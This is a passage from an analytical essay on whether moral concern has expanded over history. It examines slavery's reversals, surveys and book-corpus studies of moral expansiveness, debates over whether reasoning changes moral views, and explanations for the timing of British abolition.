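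The growth of Atlantic slavery may not have been a contraction of the moral circle. Europeans had largely stopped enslaving fellow Christians, but they had not decided that nobody should be a slave, so Africans may have had little standing to lose. Merchants and planters had found a profitable new way to exploit outsiders, as factory farmers later did with animals. But in some places colonists did take away protection that people already had. In 1656 Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an English planter and an African woman, won her freedom in Virginia, partly because her father was free and she was a baptised Christian. The colony then removed both of these grounds, deciding in 1662 that children would inherit their mother's status and in 1667 that baptism did not make a slave free.

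France reversed itself much faster. In February 1794 the revolutionary Convention abolished slavery in every French colony and made the men living there citizens, whatever their colour. In 1802 Napoleon's government kept slavery in Martinique, where a British occupation had prevented abolition, and restored it in Guadeloupe, where former slaves had been free for about eight years. France did not abolish slavery again until 1848.

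The French public probably did not come to care about the enslaved by 1794, when the Convention abolished slavery, and stop caring by 1802, when Napoleon restored it. The Convention acted after the revolt in Saint-Domingue, while it was fighting Britain and Spain for the colony, and Napoleon wanted a profitable empire. The abolition is therefore no better evidence that concern had grown than the restoration is that it had shrunk. Hunt treats the abolition as a consequence of the new belief in human rights, but the decree alone doesn't establish that.

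The third reversal took place in the American South. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. White southerners first used violence and fraud to keep Black men from voting, and from 1890 their state governments added poll taxes, literacy tests and similar devices. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900. Most Black southerners could not vote freely again until the 1960s.

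The disenfranchisement of Black southerners was mainly a loss in the depth of moral concern, since no state restored chattel slavery. Many white southerners had never accepted Black voters as equals and had tolerated them only while the federal government enforced the law. Northern politicians' conduct is better evidence of declining concern, because they had passed the Fifteenth Amendment and could have gone on defending it. In 1891 the Senate shelved a bill to supervise federal elections. Senators could do this while still giving Black citizens some moral weight, as long as they gave the session's other business more.

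None of the three reversals had anything like the good reason that Sauer expects behind most withdrawals of moral status. They also lasted a long time. Black southerners waited about seventy years to recover the vote, so most of the men who lost it never got it back.

### What surveys measure

Psychologists have tried to measure moral concern more directly than by studying laws. Early studies recorded only whether a person placed a being inside or outside their moral circle. Researchers doubted that this could capture degrees of concern, according to *Moral expansiveness short form*, and in 2016 Charlie Crimston and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Participants place each of thirty entities, including relatives, foreigners, murderers, chickens and redwood trees, in one of four zones. An entity scores three points in the innermost zone and zero in the zone outside all moral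 concern, so totals run from 0 to 90. Across six studies, people with higher totals were more willing to make sacrifices for distant beings.

The total combines how many entities a person includes with how much moral concern they give each one. Someone who puts ten entities in the innermost zone and leaves the other twenty outside scores 30, and so does someone who puts all thirty at the outer fringe, though these two people would treat a stranger very differently.

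In 2019, Adam Waytz and colleagues compared American liberals and conservatives in seven studies. In one, participants divided 100 points among sixteen groups, from their immediate family to everything in existence. Conservatives gave more points to the nearer groups, and liberals gave more to the farther ones. Some readers concluded that liberals care more about strangers than about their own families.

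Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, tested that conclusion on a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four online samples totalling 3,201 people, and a new sample of 899. In every political group, people cared most about those closest to them. Law told PsyPost that earlier tasks were built on the assumption that concern spreads outward step by step, so they could not properly detect whether caring about distant beings came at the expense of closer ones.

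In Lecky's sequence, moral concern reaches all humanity before it reaches animals, but concern does not always spread in that order. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) drew on surveys of 7,443 students and on national samples totalling 640,178 people. At least a quarter of participants valued nature above human beings, and about 35 per cent valued human beings above nature.

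A single survey cannot show whether people's moral concern has changed over time. Suppose that this year twenty-year-olds average 60 on the expansiveness scale and seventy-year-olds average 50. If each generation grows up with wider concern and keeps it, the national average will rise as older people die. If everyone's concern narrows with age, today's twenty-year-olds will average 50 when they reach seventy, and the national average will stay the same. Either pattern would produce this year's results, so researchers would have to ask the same questions again in 2046 and 2076 to tell them apart.

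Age may affect the answers. *The developmental origins of moral concern* finds that moral boundaries widen during childhood and distinguishes this from widening over history. Marshall and colleagues (2025) review research in which younger children were sometimes more willing than older children and adults to say that distant others deserve help. Whichever pattern holds, a difference between age groups is not a historical trend.

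### Two centuries of books

Researchers cannot give the Moral Expansiveness Scale to the Britons of 1787, so some have studied what people wrote, and they have reached opposite conclusions. In *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, the economist Michael Jetter (2024) counted words in about 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. He classed words about care and fairness as universal, and words about loyalty and authority as communal. In American English, universal words fell from 0.39 per cent of all words in the first decade to 0.33 per cent in the last, while communal words rose from 0.65 to 0.72 per cent. The balance shifted away from universal words in every case, though it partly recovered in several after about 1950. The 2025 journal version reported the same decline in Chinese, Russian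 and Hebrew.

Jetter also tested whether reasoning is associated with universal concern, using words such as "because" and "effect" as a rough measure of reasoning. When these words became more common, universal language did too, but communal language increased more. This is consistent with the suspicion that people reason as readily for their own group as for humanity.

In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) studied 84 nouns for relatives, allies, outsiders, marginalised people, animals and natural features. For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they measured whether English books associated each noun more with words of concern, such as "compassion", or with words of indifference, such as "neglect". The nouns moved towards concern overall, and words for marginalised people, such as "pauper" and "disabled",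 moved further than words for family and allies. The researchers call the trends "generally quite modest", and the differences between groups were usually larger than the changes over time.

The two results are compatible, because writers could use words like "compassion" less often and still apply them to more kinds of people. Neither method measures moral concern very well. Furman appealed to "justice" in defending slavery, which Jetter's method would count as universal language, and an abolitionist who wrote about loyalty to Britain would add to the communal total. The universal count could also fall without any change in morality if writers came to prefer concrete words to abstract ones. Leach and colleagues include "concerning" among their words of concern, so a dry report concerning paupers might be counted as sympathy for them. Jetter's figures start in 1800 and those of Leach and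 colleagues in the 1830s, so neither study covers the years when the British campaign against the slave trade began. Book writers were also never representative of the population.

### What would count against a tendency

Defenders of the expanding circle can accept all the reversals. Sauer says there will always be episodes of decline, but that things get better over the course of history. Singer likewise claims a tendency without a timetable. A stock market can rise over a century and still crash several times, so three reversals do not refute either claim. But this reply has to limit how long a reversal can last, because otherwise no history could count against the tendency.

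Random change could also explain an apparent widening of the circle. Gwern borrows this explanation from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who compared the growth of complexity in evolution to a drunkard's walk beside a wall. The drunkard has no destination, but he usually ends up further from the wall than he started because he cannot go through it. If early human groups cared about hardly anyone outside the tribe, their circles could not shrink much, so random changes would have widened the average circle even if nothing favoured expansion. An escalator of reason, by contrast, should keep favouring expansion after the circle has moved well away from its minimum.

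To test whether the circle has widened, historians would need to choose a sample of societies without knowing what happened to them later, and decide in advance which beings to track. These should include prisoners, conquered peoples and animals as well as the groups whose campaigns succeeded. At regular intervals, say every 25 years, researchers would record who had any protection and how much, with separate entries for law, custom and stated belief. Those who claim that the circle has widened would also have to say beforehand how long a reversal could last and what conditions would excuse it. Threat could be one such condition, since Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts that the circle contracts when people feel threatened, but researchers would have to measure the threat separately from the contraction.

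Suppose such a record contained twenty changes in the standing of groups that were already well away from the minimum, and fifteen were expansions. If expansions and contractions were equally likely, fifteen or more expansions would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes that the changes are independent, but those in the history of abolition were not. Britain pressed other countries to give up the slave trade by treaty and with its navy, so a dozen abolitions on the list might owe much to Britain's own.

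## Whether reasoning changes enough minds

Even if moral concern has followed no steady trend, slavery went from being generally accepted to being generally condemned. Reasoning was a direct cause of that change only if it substantially altered many people's beliefs. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether reasoning can do this.

### The lawyer and the judge

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that intuition produces most moral judgments and that reasoning comes afterwards. An intuition, as he uses the word, is a verdict of good or bad that appears suddenly, without the person being aware of any steps leading to it. Reasoning is conscious, takes effort and proceeds in steps. Kohlberg had pictured people as judges who weigh the evidence before deciding, but Haidt thinks they are more like lawyers, who already have a side and look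 for arguments when asked for them.

Jonathan Haidt's best-known evidence is the story of a brother and sister who sleep together, but he and two colleagues had also asked Americans and Brazilians about a broader range of offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning the toilet with the national flag. Most people agreed that nobody was hurt, but still usually said the acts were wrong. Their expected discomfort at seeing an act predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about whether it was harmful.

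Haidt also questions evidence that seems to show reasoning shapes moral views. People who believe that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and some psychologists had concluded that the belief causes the opposition. Haidt replies that the opposition could just as well cause the belief. The same doubt applies to Richard Furman, who thought slaves were at least as happy as the free poor. He may have supported slavery partly because he thought this, or he may have come to think it because he already supported slavery.

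Private reasoning plays only a small part in Haidt's theory. He allows that a person may override a weak intuition by logic, or imagine someone else's position and so gain a new intuition that competes with the first. He thinks both are rare, except perhaps among philosophers, and that people usually change their minds because of other people. A friend's disapproval can be enough without any argument, and when an argument does work, Haidt thinks it does so by triggering a new intuition in the listener.

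Haidt offered the theory as a plausible alternative, "not as an established fact", because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment. The theory also fits slavery less well than the case of the brother and sister. People ran out of reasons for condemning the siblings because Haidt had written the story to exclude those reasons, whereas anyone who objects to whipping can point to the harm it does. The theory mainly explains how people reach a verdict within seconds, and that verdict may depend on earlier reasoning. A woman might have felt instant disgust at the slave trade in 1788 because an argument had persuaded her in 1780.

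Some of the dispute is about the word "reasoning". In a chapter, May and Kumar argue that people can reason unconsciously. Someone who decides to avoid a Mr Williams, and ten days later jumps behind a wall on seeing him, has drawn an inference without noticing it. By this definition, some of Haidt's intuitions would count as reasoning. This may well be a better description of the mind, but it makes the historical claim harder to test, because people can't describe reasoning they didn't notice in their letters or diaries.

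### Consistency reasoning, step by step

Kumar and Campbell agree with Haidt that feelings are central to moral judgment. They think reasoning can still change people's views by setting one feeling against another. Consistency reasoning, as they describe it, goes roughly like this:

1. A person reacts quickly to two cases, and reacts differently to each.
2. She notices, or someone points out, that the cases seem alike in every way that matters.
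3. The mismatch bothers her, which gives her a motive to remove it.
4. She either gives up the reaction she finds harder to defend or proposes a relevant difference between the cases.
5. If she proposes a difference, she tries it on a further case, and the process may start again.

One of their examples comes from German-occupied Norway, where a family was nursing Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter who had collapsed at their door, nearly dead. The mother decided they must give him up, because the Germans would murder the whole family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She could see no relevant difference between the two young men, and the family felt bound to save Jan.

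She could have answered, just as consistently, that the family in Oslo should surrender Marius, but her love for her son ruled that out. The comparison put pressure on her to change one of her judgments, and her feelings determined which one. It probably also helped that Jan was a fellow Norwegian.

Better knowledge is supposed to turn such reasoning towards progress by making it harder to find a difference that would justify treating another group worse. Kumar and Campbell (2023) apply this to Britain in *Precis of A Better Ape*. They describe some fifty years of debate in churches, pubs, public meetings and Parliament, during which abolitionists grew from a small minority into a sizeable majority. Most white Britons had thought Africans less intelligent and lacking in moral character. Eyewitness reports and speeches by former slaves corrected these beliefs, and many people then realised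 that if it was wrong to treat white people as property, it was also wrong to treat Africans that way.

They add that this depended on open debate and on "integration between white and Black people". The word "integration" doesn't fit Georgian Britain well, since a few former slaves spoke or wrote for a large white public. The precis also gives no figures for how many people learned the facts or changed their minds.

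The theory fits gay rights better. May explains in *Moral Progress for Better Apes* that people can conceal their sexual orientation and that gay people are born into every kind of family. Many Americans who condemned homosexuality therefore discovered that they already loved someone gay. They could reject that person, accept gay people generally, or find some difference between their relative and other gay people. Because they loved the person, rejection was painful and any such difference was hard to believe. As attitudes and laws changed, more gay people came out, and more of their relatives had to make the same choice.

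Slavery offered fewer occasions of this kind, and people did not always respond to them as the theory predicts. Some slaveholders fathered children with women they owned, and many kept their own children as slaves. The philosopher Louise Antony raises a similar problem in her review of Kumar and Campbell's *A Better Ape* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Slaveholding families lived in close and often intimate contact with the people they enslaved, yet slavery lasted for generations. Kumar and Campbell explain this by "role segregation", meaning that the two groups shared houses but not social positions. Antony thinks a theory that can add a new kind of segregation whenever contact fails is almost too vague to evaluate. Kumar and Campbell reply in *Response to Louise Antony* (2023) that her review misrepresents their ideas.

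May, who is more sympathetic, also doubts that integration is the important condition. Black and white people meet more often in Alabama than in California, but racism is no less common in Alabama. He thinks arguments work when people trust and respect each other. Megan Phelps-Roper, for instance, left the fiercely anti-gay Westboro Baptist Church after strangers on Twitter argued with her kindly. But if reasoning requires respect for the other side, some moral progress has to happen before the reasoning can start. May recognizes this and suggests that civility and intellectual humility could get people reasoning together before they respect each other. Neither would have helped an enslaved person whose owner did not regard him as someone to argue with.

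### Three kinds of reasoning

Kumar and May distinguish consistency reasoning from principle reasoning and social proof, and argue that all three can contribute to progress. A Briton who opposed slavery because everyone has a right to liberty would have used principle reasoning. One who compared an African family with her own would have used consistency reasoning. Social proof means taking other people's opinions or conduct as evidence, as she might have done if the neighbours whose judgment she trusted had all signed a petition against slavery.

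Counting social proof as reasoning makes it much easier to show that reasoning changes many minds, but it also changes the claim. Rehren and Blunden count conformity among the means by which a few people's reasoning spreads to everybody else. Kumar and May could therefore treat a signature as evidence that reasoning was a direct cause, while their critics could treat the same signature as evidence that it was an indirect one. Social proof can also hold reform back. In *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption*, May and Kumar (2023) say that social proof and motivated reasoning lead people to resist the moral case against eating meat. Similarly, a Londoner in 1750 could see that nearly every respectable person he knew took sugar, and infer that slave-grown sugar was acceptable.

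The developmental psychologists Melanie Killen and Audun Dahl defend reasoning more broadly, arguing that it lets children and adults notice unequal treatment, question stereotypes and reject an authority that supports unfairness. For example, adolescents may recognise that past inequality gives some people a worse start, and that members of a group differ among themselves. These abilities are useful to a reformer, but the argument needs evidence that people use them often enough to change a society.

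### Half a point on a seven-point scale

Rehren and Blunden found that Kumar and Campbell, in everything they had published on the subject, cited three papers as evidence that consistency reasoning changes people's moral opinions. All three study order effects, in which people judge the same case differently depending on what they read before it, and none mentions consistency reasoning.

In one of these, published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman used versions of the trolley problem, some like pushing the stranger off the footbridge ("Push") and some like diverting the trolley ("Switch"). Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Reading Push first made them more likely to rate the two alike and moved their rating of Switch by half a point on average. Kumar and Campbell think the natural explanation is that people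 saw no relevant difference between the cases and adjusted the second judgment to match the first.

Some psychologists instead think that people update their beliefs unevenly as they read new cases, and others that the first case draws attention to a causal structure which readers then carry over to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* entry treats sensitivity to order as a lapse of clear thinking that even professional philosophers are prone to, though it mentions Campbell and Kumar's more hopeful view. The effect is also lopsided, which is a problem for their view. If people simply wanted to treat like cases alike, those who approved of Switch first should have been just as ready to approve of Push.

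Even if consistency reasoning explains the whole effect, half a point is less than a tenth of the scale, and someone who goes from defending slavery to condemning it has to cross most of the scale. Rehren and Blunden consider whether small shifts might add up. A person who starts at 6 and loses half a point each time she reasons would reach 2 after eight occasions if every shift lasted. If half of her accumulated movement faded before each new occasion, she would never get more than one point from where she began, however often she reasoned. So the theory requires people to reason about the subject fairly regularly and the shifts to last. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that has measured either in everyday life.

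It is also unclear whether trolley problems reveal much about equality. Nobody in them belongs to a despised group, and the participants have no money at stake. Yet almost 80 per cent of the published studies in one systematic review of reasoning and moral judgment used dilemmas of this type. Most of those studies tried to make people reflect more, or less, and found no significant effect on their judgments. However, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a newer experiment in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences. Greater sensitivity to norms might not promote equality in a society whose norms are bad.

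Studies of real behaviour give reasoning somewhat better support. Kumar and May (2023), in *Why Bother with Political Arguments?*, cite the experiments in which arguments raised charitable donations. They also describe a college ethics class in which researchers randomly assigned students to study an argument for vegetarianism or one for giving to charity. Those who studied the argument for vegetarianism bought less meat from the dining hall. Random assignment rules out the possibility that students who already disliked meat chose the vegetarian reading. But the students may have bought less meat because they pitied the animals or wanted their classmates' approval, rather than because they followed the argument.

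Kumar and May's individual examples are less useful. Jerry Taylor, who used to write talking points for climate sceptics, became a climate activist after colleagues he respected showed him flaws in his arguments. The science writer Bethany Brookshire publicly withdrew a complaint about sexism in emails she received after she counted them. Both changed their minds for good reasons, but mainly about facts, and Kumar and May need examples of people who went on to change their moral views.

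### Three hundred who learned and three hundred who changed

Kumar and Campbell could rely on history instead of experiments, by showing that in a particular period better knowledge led to new moral beliefs through reasoning. Rehren and Blunden reply that this requires showing three things before turning to the role of reasoning: that the people who learned the facts also tended to change their moral views, that the learning came first, and that no common cause explains why the two went together.

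Over ten years in a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 300 learn what happens on slave ships and 300 turn against the slave trade. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 30 per cent of the learners, or 90 people, to turn against the trade. The middle column of the table shows that case, and the last column shows a town in which 250 people did both.

| | Overlap expected by chance | Large overlap |
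|---|---|---|
| Learned the facts and changed their view | 90 | 250 |
| Learned the facts only | 210 | 50 |
| Changed their view only | 210 | 50 |
| Neither | 490 | 650 |

In the town where 90 people both learned the facts and changed their minds, 30 per cent of the learners changed, the same share as among everyone else. In the town where this overlap was 250, 83 per cent of the learners changed, compared with 7 per cent of everyone else. A historian who had only the totals could not tell the two towns apart, because in each one 300 people learned the facts and 300 changed their minds, and for the real towns of the 1780s even those totals are guesses.

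Even an overlap of 250 would not show whether people learned the facts before they turned against the trade. Those who had already turned against it had more reason to buy Equiano's book or go to hear a former slave speak. The same problem affects theories that credit public argument. Killen and Dahl, for example, attribute the influence of the climate activist Greta Thunberg to the reasoning in her speeches. But people often make speeches for a cause that is already gaining support for other reasons, and their listeners may have come because they already agreed.

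Shared causes are harder to rule out. Suppose 300 of the townspeople belong to a chapel whose minister reads out reports from the slave ships and also preaches that the trade is a sin. Of these, 273 learn the facts and 273 turn against the trade. In the rest of the town, only 27 people learn the facts and only 27 turn against the trade. Suppose also that, both inside and outside the chapel, learning the facts has no effect on whether someone turns against the trade. About 248 chapel members would still do both by chance, along with one person from the rest of the town. The total of 249 is almost exactly the overlap that looked impressive, though nobody has drawn any conclusion from the facts.

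Rehren and Blunden list several factors that might explain both why people seek information about other groups and why they adopt more inclusive views. Open-minded people may be more likely to do both. Education, rising prosperity or pressure to agree with one's neighbours could also have both effects. Rehren and Blunden don't say that any of these was responsible, but they object that Kumar and Campbell don't discuss the possibility.

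Even if a historian could show that the facts changed people's minds, the facts might have done so by arousing feelings such as pity, as research on contact between groups would suggest, rather than by prompting reasoning. Readers might also have reasoned in some other way, perhaps from a religious principle, which would support Singer's account as well as Kumar and Campbell's. Researchers can't separate these possibilities because they have no measurements of how people reasoned at the time. Rehren and Blunden conclude that the attempt to prove that reasoning directly caused particular historical reforms is, at least for the moment, "dead".

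### Is this too much to ask?

Very few historical explanations would meet this standard. Appiah's theory fails it, because nobody measured Sheffield cutlers' sense of honour before and after they signed petitions, and Buchanan and Powell's theory about feeling safe fails it too. Rehren and Blunden accept that the rival accounts also need evidence, though they expect it to come more from history, political science and economics than from psychology. They defend the high standard by arguing that claims about what changes millions of minds are very ambitious. They also reject the defence that philosophers are only proposing bold ideas for others to test, since Kumar and Campbell advise activists based on their theory and call progress through reasoning "more reliable and durable than moral progress by any other means".

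Still, historians can do better than compare two totals. A diary may record what someone read, when she read it and what she thought a month later. The theories also predict different opinions for the same person. Someone who opposed the slave trade because Africans do not differ from Europeans in any way that matters should have opposed slavery in the colonies as well, while someone moved only by descriptions of slave ships might not have. Enough letters and diaries could show that reasoning changed some people's minds, and perhaps that it did so more often than its critics suspect. They would not show what share of the public changed their minds this way, because people who kept diaries about their moral opinions were probably more reflective than their neighbours.

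The most important reply for abolition is that reasoning may have been an indirect cause, a possibility Rehren and Blunden deliberately leave out of their critique. An indirect role fits the psychological evidence much better than a direct one. Landy (2019), in *Cautiously optimistic rationalism may not be cautious enough*, argues that good reasoners can reach moral knowledge but that most people are not good reasoners. If so, a few people could have worked out the case against slavery and the rest could have picked it up from them. Haidt's theory also allows for this, because in it people's arguments mainly affect other people.

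However, adopting an argument is different from copying a conclusion. If a thousand people change their minds because they follow the reasoning of a sermon, reasoning is still a direct cause, even if none of them could have written the sermon. This distinction is very hard to apply to a congregation, because most listeners probably followed some of the argument and also admired the preacher.

Defenders of the direct version would also have to give up some of their claims if they adopted the indirect one. Kumar and Campbell could no longer expect most people's new beliefs to last when fashions change, and Pinker could no longer say that everyone's thinking improved.

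The critique has prompted little published debate. As of November 2025, the PhilArchive record for Rehren and Blunden's paper listed only two later works that cite it, an article by Blunden himself and a handbook chapter by Kumar and May. Kumar and May argue that pessimism about reasoning often rests on caricatures of it and on weak or misread evidence. Sauer, in *Trust the Process*, still lists moral reasoning among the proposed mechanisms of progress, alongside rival mechanisms such as struggles over prestige.

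### Unproven is not false

Rehren and Blunden say that nobody knows whether reasoning affects moral progress, and that the evidence offered for such an effect should not make anyone more confident of it. Whether they are right about the evidence depends on how well the rival explanations account for the same findings. Suppose someone thinks the theory has a 50 per cent chance of being true. Learning about order effects should leave her at 50 per cent if they are equally likely whether the theory is true or false, but should move her to about 55 per cent if they are a fifth more likely when it is true.

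"No more confident" seems about right for the trolley experiments, but it is too harsh for the evidence as a whole, because the students who studied an argument did then buy less meat. The many experiments in which extra reflection made no difference count a little against the idea that reasoning produces large, quick changes, but they hardly bear on whether it produces small ones over thirty years of sermons, pamphlets and arguments at dinner.

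To look for evidence against the theory, rather than just note the lack of evidence for it, researchers could question the same few thousand people every few months about a moral issue that is still in dispute, recording what they had learned, whom they had talked to and how they had thought about it. If those who changed their minds for good had seldom reasoned about the issue beforehand, or had reasoned no more than those who didn't change their minds, that would be strong evidence against the direct version of the theory. Rehren and Blunden recommend similar research on how often people use consistency reasoning in daily life and whether its effects persist.

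## Why abolition succeeded in Britain when it did

Reasoning and empathy existed long before the 1780s, when Britons began the campaign against slavery that they sustained until they won. To explain the campaign's timing, historians have pointed to a lost war, a failing sugar economy, the growth of markets, revolts by enslaved people and the rise of industry. These explanations differ considerably in how large a role they leave for reasoning and empathy.

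### From four signatures to more than a million

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery. They cited the Golden Rule and said it made no difference "what generation, descent or Colour" people were (quoted in Anthis and Anthis, 2017, *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*). Other Quakers passed the document from one meeting to the next, decided the matter was too weighty for them, and put it aside. Many Quakers owned slaves, and for decades the few who objected mostly annoyed the rest. At a meeting in 1738, Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados, ran a sword through a hollow book with a bladder of red juice inside, splashing the people sitting nearby. By 1776 Philadelphia's Quakers were expelling members who refused to free their slaves. British Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, but the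 Commons dismissed the petition.

English judges had long disagreed about whether slavery was legal in England itself. Chief Justice Holt said in 1701 that a black person became free on arriving there. Two government law officers gave the opposite opinion in 1729. Holt's statement was much more sweeping than Lord Mansfield's far better-known 1772 ruling in the case of James Somerset, but it did not start a movement.

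The movement began in May 1787, when twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London. They decided to attack the slave trade before slavery itself, because they expected that planters who could not buy new captives would have to improve their treatment of the people they already enslaved. Thomas Clarkson, a young Cambridge graduate, travelled the country collecting evidence. The committee printed a plan showing 454 people packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. According to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*, the ship had carried 609 on an earlier voyage.

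ECPPEC's *Slavery, Abolition & Black Voters* reports that Parliament received over 100 petitions in three months of 1788, and UK Parliament's *The history of petitions* reports more than 100,000 signatures that year. Manchester alone supplied about 11,000, a fifth of the town's population. Parliament limited how many captives a ship could carry, but in 1791 the Commons rejected the first abolition bill by 163 votes to 88.

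Campaigners responded by asking people to stop buying sugar grown by slaves, and Clarkson estimated that 300,000 did. In 1792 a second campaign produced 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. That April the home secretary, Henry Dundas, had the word "gradually" added to a motion for abolition (Mullen 2021, *Henry Dundas*). The Commons passed the amended motion and later set 1796 as the date, but the Lords put off a decision.

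By then the French Revolution had turned violent, and in 1793 Britain went to war with France. Mass petitions and talk of the rights of man now looked like the first steps towards revolution in Britain. The committee did not meet between 1797 and 1804, while William Wilberforce, the movement's leader in the Commons, kept introducing bills that failed.

Abolitionists got round this with an act of 1806 that stopped British traders from supplying the colonies of foreign powers. Its supporters presented it largely as a way to hurt the enemy in wartime, but by some estimates it ended two-thirds of the British slave trade. The prime minister, Lord Grenville, then introduced full abolition himself. The Lords agreed to the second reading by 100 votes to 34, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*, and the Commons followed by 283 to 16. There was no wave of petitions in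 1807 like the one in 1792. CEME's *William Wilberforce* (2024) attributes the long delay to vested interests, parliamentary procedure, the House of Lords and the wavering of an earlier prime minister, William Pitt, none of which has much to do with public opinion.

More than 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies when the ban took effect. History of Parliament's *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (2020) calls the movement "moribund" for much of the next fifteen years. The main exception was 1814, when a peace treaty allowed France to trade slaves for five more years and about a fifth of British adults signed petitions in protest. In 1823 a new society began asking for better treatment of enslaved people and gradual emancipation. Colonial assemblies ignored the reforms London recommended, and from 1830 the campaigners demanded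 immediate freedom. In 1833 Parliament received more than 5,000 petitions with well over a million signatures. It then passed an act that began the process of freeing more than 800,000 people and paid their owners £20 million, about 5 per cent of the country's annual output.

### A lost war and a useful cause

Christopher Brown thinks that most eighteenth-century Britons who gave slavery any thought could see it was wrong, but that this made very little difference. He compares them to people today who know how farm animals live and still eat meat. He asks what makes people act on a view they already hold, and his answer in this case is the American Revolution.

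Before the American Revolutionary War, hardly anyone with power in the British Empire had a reason to raise the subject of slavery. It enriched merchants, planters and the Treasury, and slaveholders on both sides of the Caribbean would have fought any attempt by London to interfere. Brown points out that Americans rebelled over the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, so they would probably have resisted rules about their slaves too. The quarrel between Britain and the colonies ended this silence. American patriots blamed British merchants for bringing slaves to America, and the British asked why people who bought slaves were making speeches about liberty. Neither side did much for the enslaved at first, but both had treated slavery as shameful.

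After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became useful to several groups with other aims. Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, mentions Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to strengthen their group identity. Clarkson hoped to make a name for himself. Brown thinks nearly every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to them, with the possible exception of the Philadelphia teacher Anthony Benezet, but he doesn't think this made them insincere.

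Brown's theory explains better than its rivals why abolition succeeded in Britain and why it succeeded when it did. Britain was the only slave-trading power that had just lost a war to slaveholders who constantly talked about freedom. The theory is less helpful in explaining why 11,000 people in Manchester signed a petition, since few of them were trying to strengthen a denomination or redeem the empire. Tam's argument about national honour may partly explain why they signed.

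In Brown's account, reasoning and sympathy changed early and deepened an existing disapproval of slavery, but neither change would have produced a committee or a petition without the war. He now gives them more weight than he did in his 2006 book *Moral Capital*. Lawyers had long justified slavery by saying that captives in a just war owed their captors labour in return for being spared death. In the mid-eighteenth century, writers began to treat this as a convenient fiction, which was an advance in reasoning. Around the same time, people came to admire strong feeling instead of trying to control it, a change close to what Hunt describes.

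### Did slavery still pay?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery had helped to finance Britain's early industry, which then no longer needed them. By the late eighteenth century, the West Indian colonies were producing expensive sugar behind protective tariffs. Manufacturers wanted open markets and had no reason to keep subsidising planters. In his view, abolitionists supplied moral language for a change that was already economically attractive.

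Seymour Drescher attacked Williams's account in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide. If Williams was right, the slave trade should have been shrinking when Britain gave it up. But British ships carried more than half of all the Africans transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar in 1805. Planters were in trouble by 1807, because Napoleon had closed much of Europe to British goods and sugar prices had fallen, but a temporary glut would have been a poor reason for Britain to abandon the trade permanently.

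The cost of abolition also counts against Williams. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's efforts against slavery cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. At the peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's ships were hunting slavers. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied Parliament's votes on whether to end these patrols and found that ideology best explained which members wanted to keep paying for them, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

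Historians have largely given up Williams's claim that slavery had stopped being profitable, but his claim that Britain's changing economy played a part in abolition has lasted better. Sugar could still make money while its share of an industrializing economy shrank, and an interest group in that position has fewer allies. Abolitionists were also safer in towns that lived by making cloth or cutlery than in Liverpool, where, according to *The Breakthrough 1787–92*, carpenters talked in 1792 of pulling down abolitionists' houses if the slave trade ended.

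If Williams was right about the decline, moral argument was mostly a cover for economic interest, and psychologists have little to explain. If Drescher was right, as the trade figures suggest, somebody had to be willing to lose money, and moral conviction becomes a much more important part of the explanation. But his evidence can't show where that conviction came from. People may be willing to pay to end slavery because they have reasoned about equality, pity the enslaved, or take pride in feeling morally superior to a rival nation such as France.

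### Markets and responsibility for distant harm

Thomas Haskell, another historian, proposed in 1985 that capitalism had changed how people thought about responsibility, apart from any effect on their interests. He started from the example of a comfortable reader who knows that someone in another country is dying of hunger today, and who could probably save that person by selling some possessions and catching a plane. Few people feel like murderers for staying at home. Haskell thought we feel responsible for a distant harm only when we see how our own conduct affects it and know a fairly ordinary way to prevent it. We therefore blame ourselves for more harms as we gain more ordinary ways to prevent them.

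Markets, he argued, gave people practice in keeping promises and foreseeing distant consequences. A merchant who signs a contract has to fulfil it months later for someone he may never meet. He prospers by foreseeing such things as how a delay in Bristol will affect a buyer in Boston. People who live this way learn to see long chains of cause and effect, and some of them eventually notice that the sugar in their tea connects them to slavery on a plantation.

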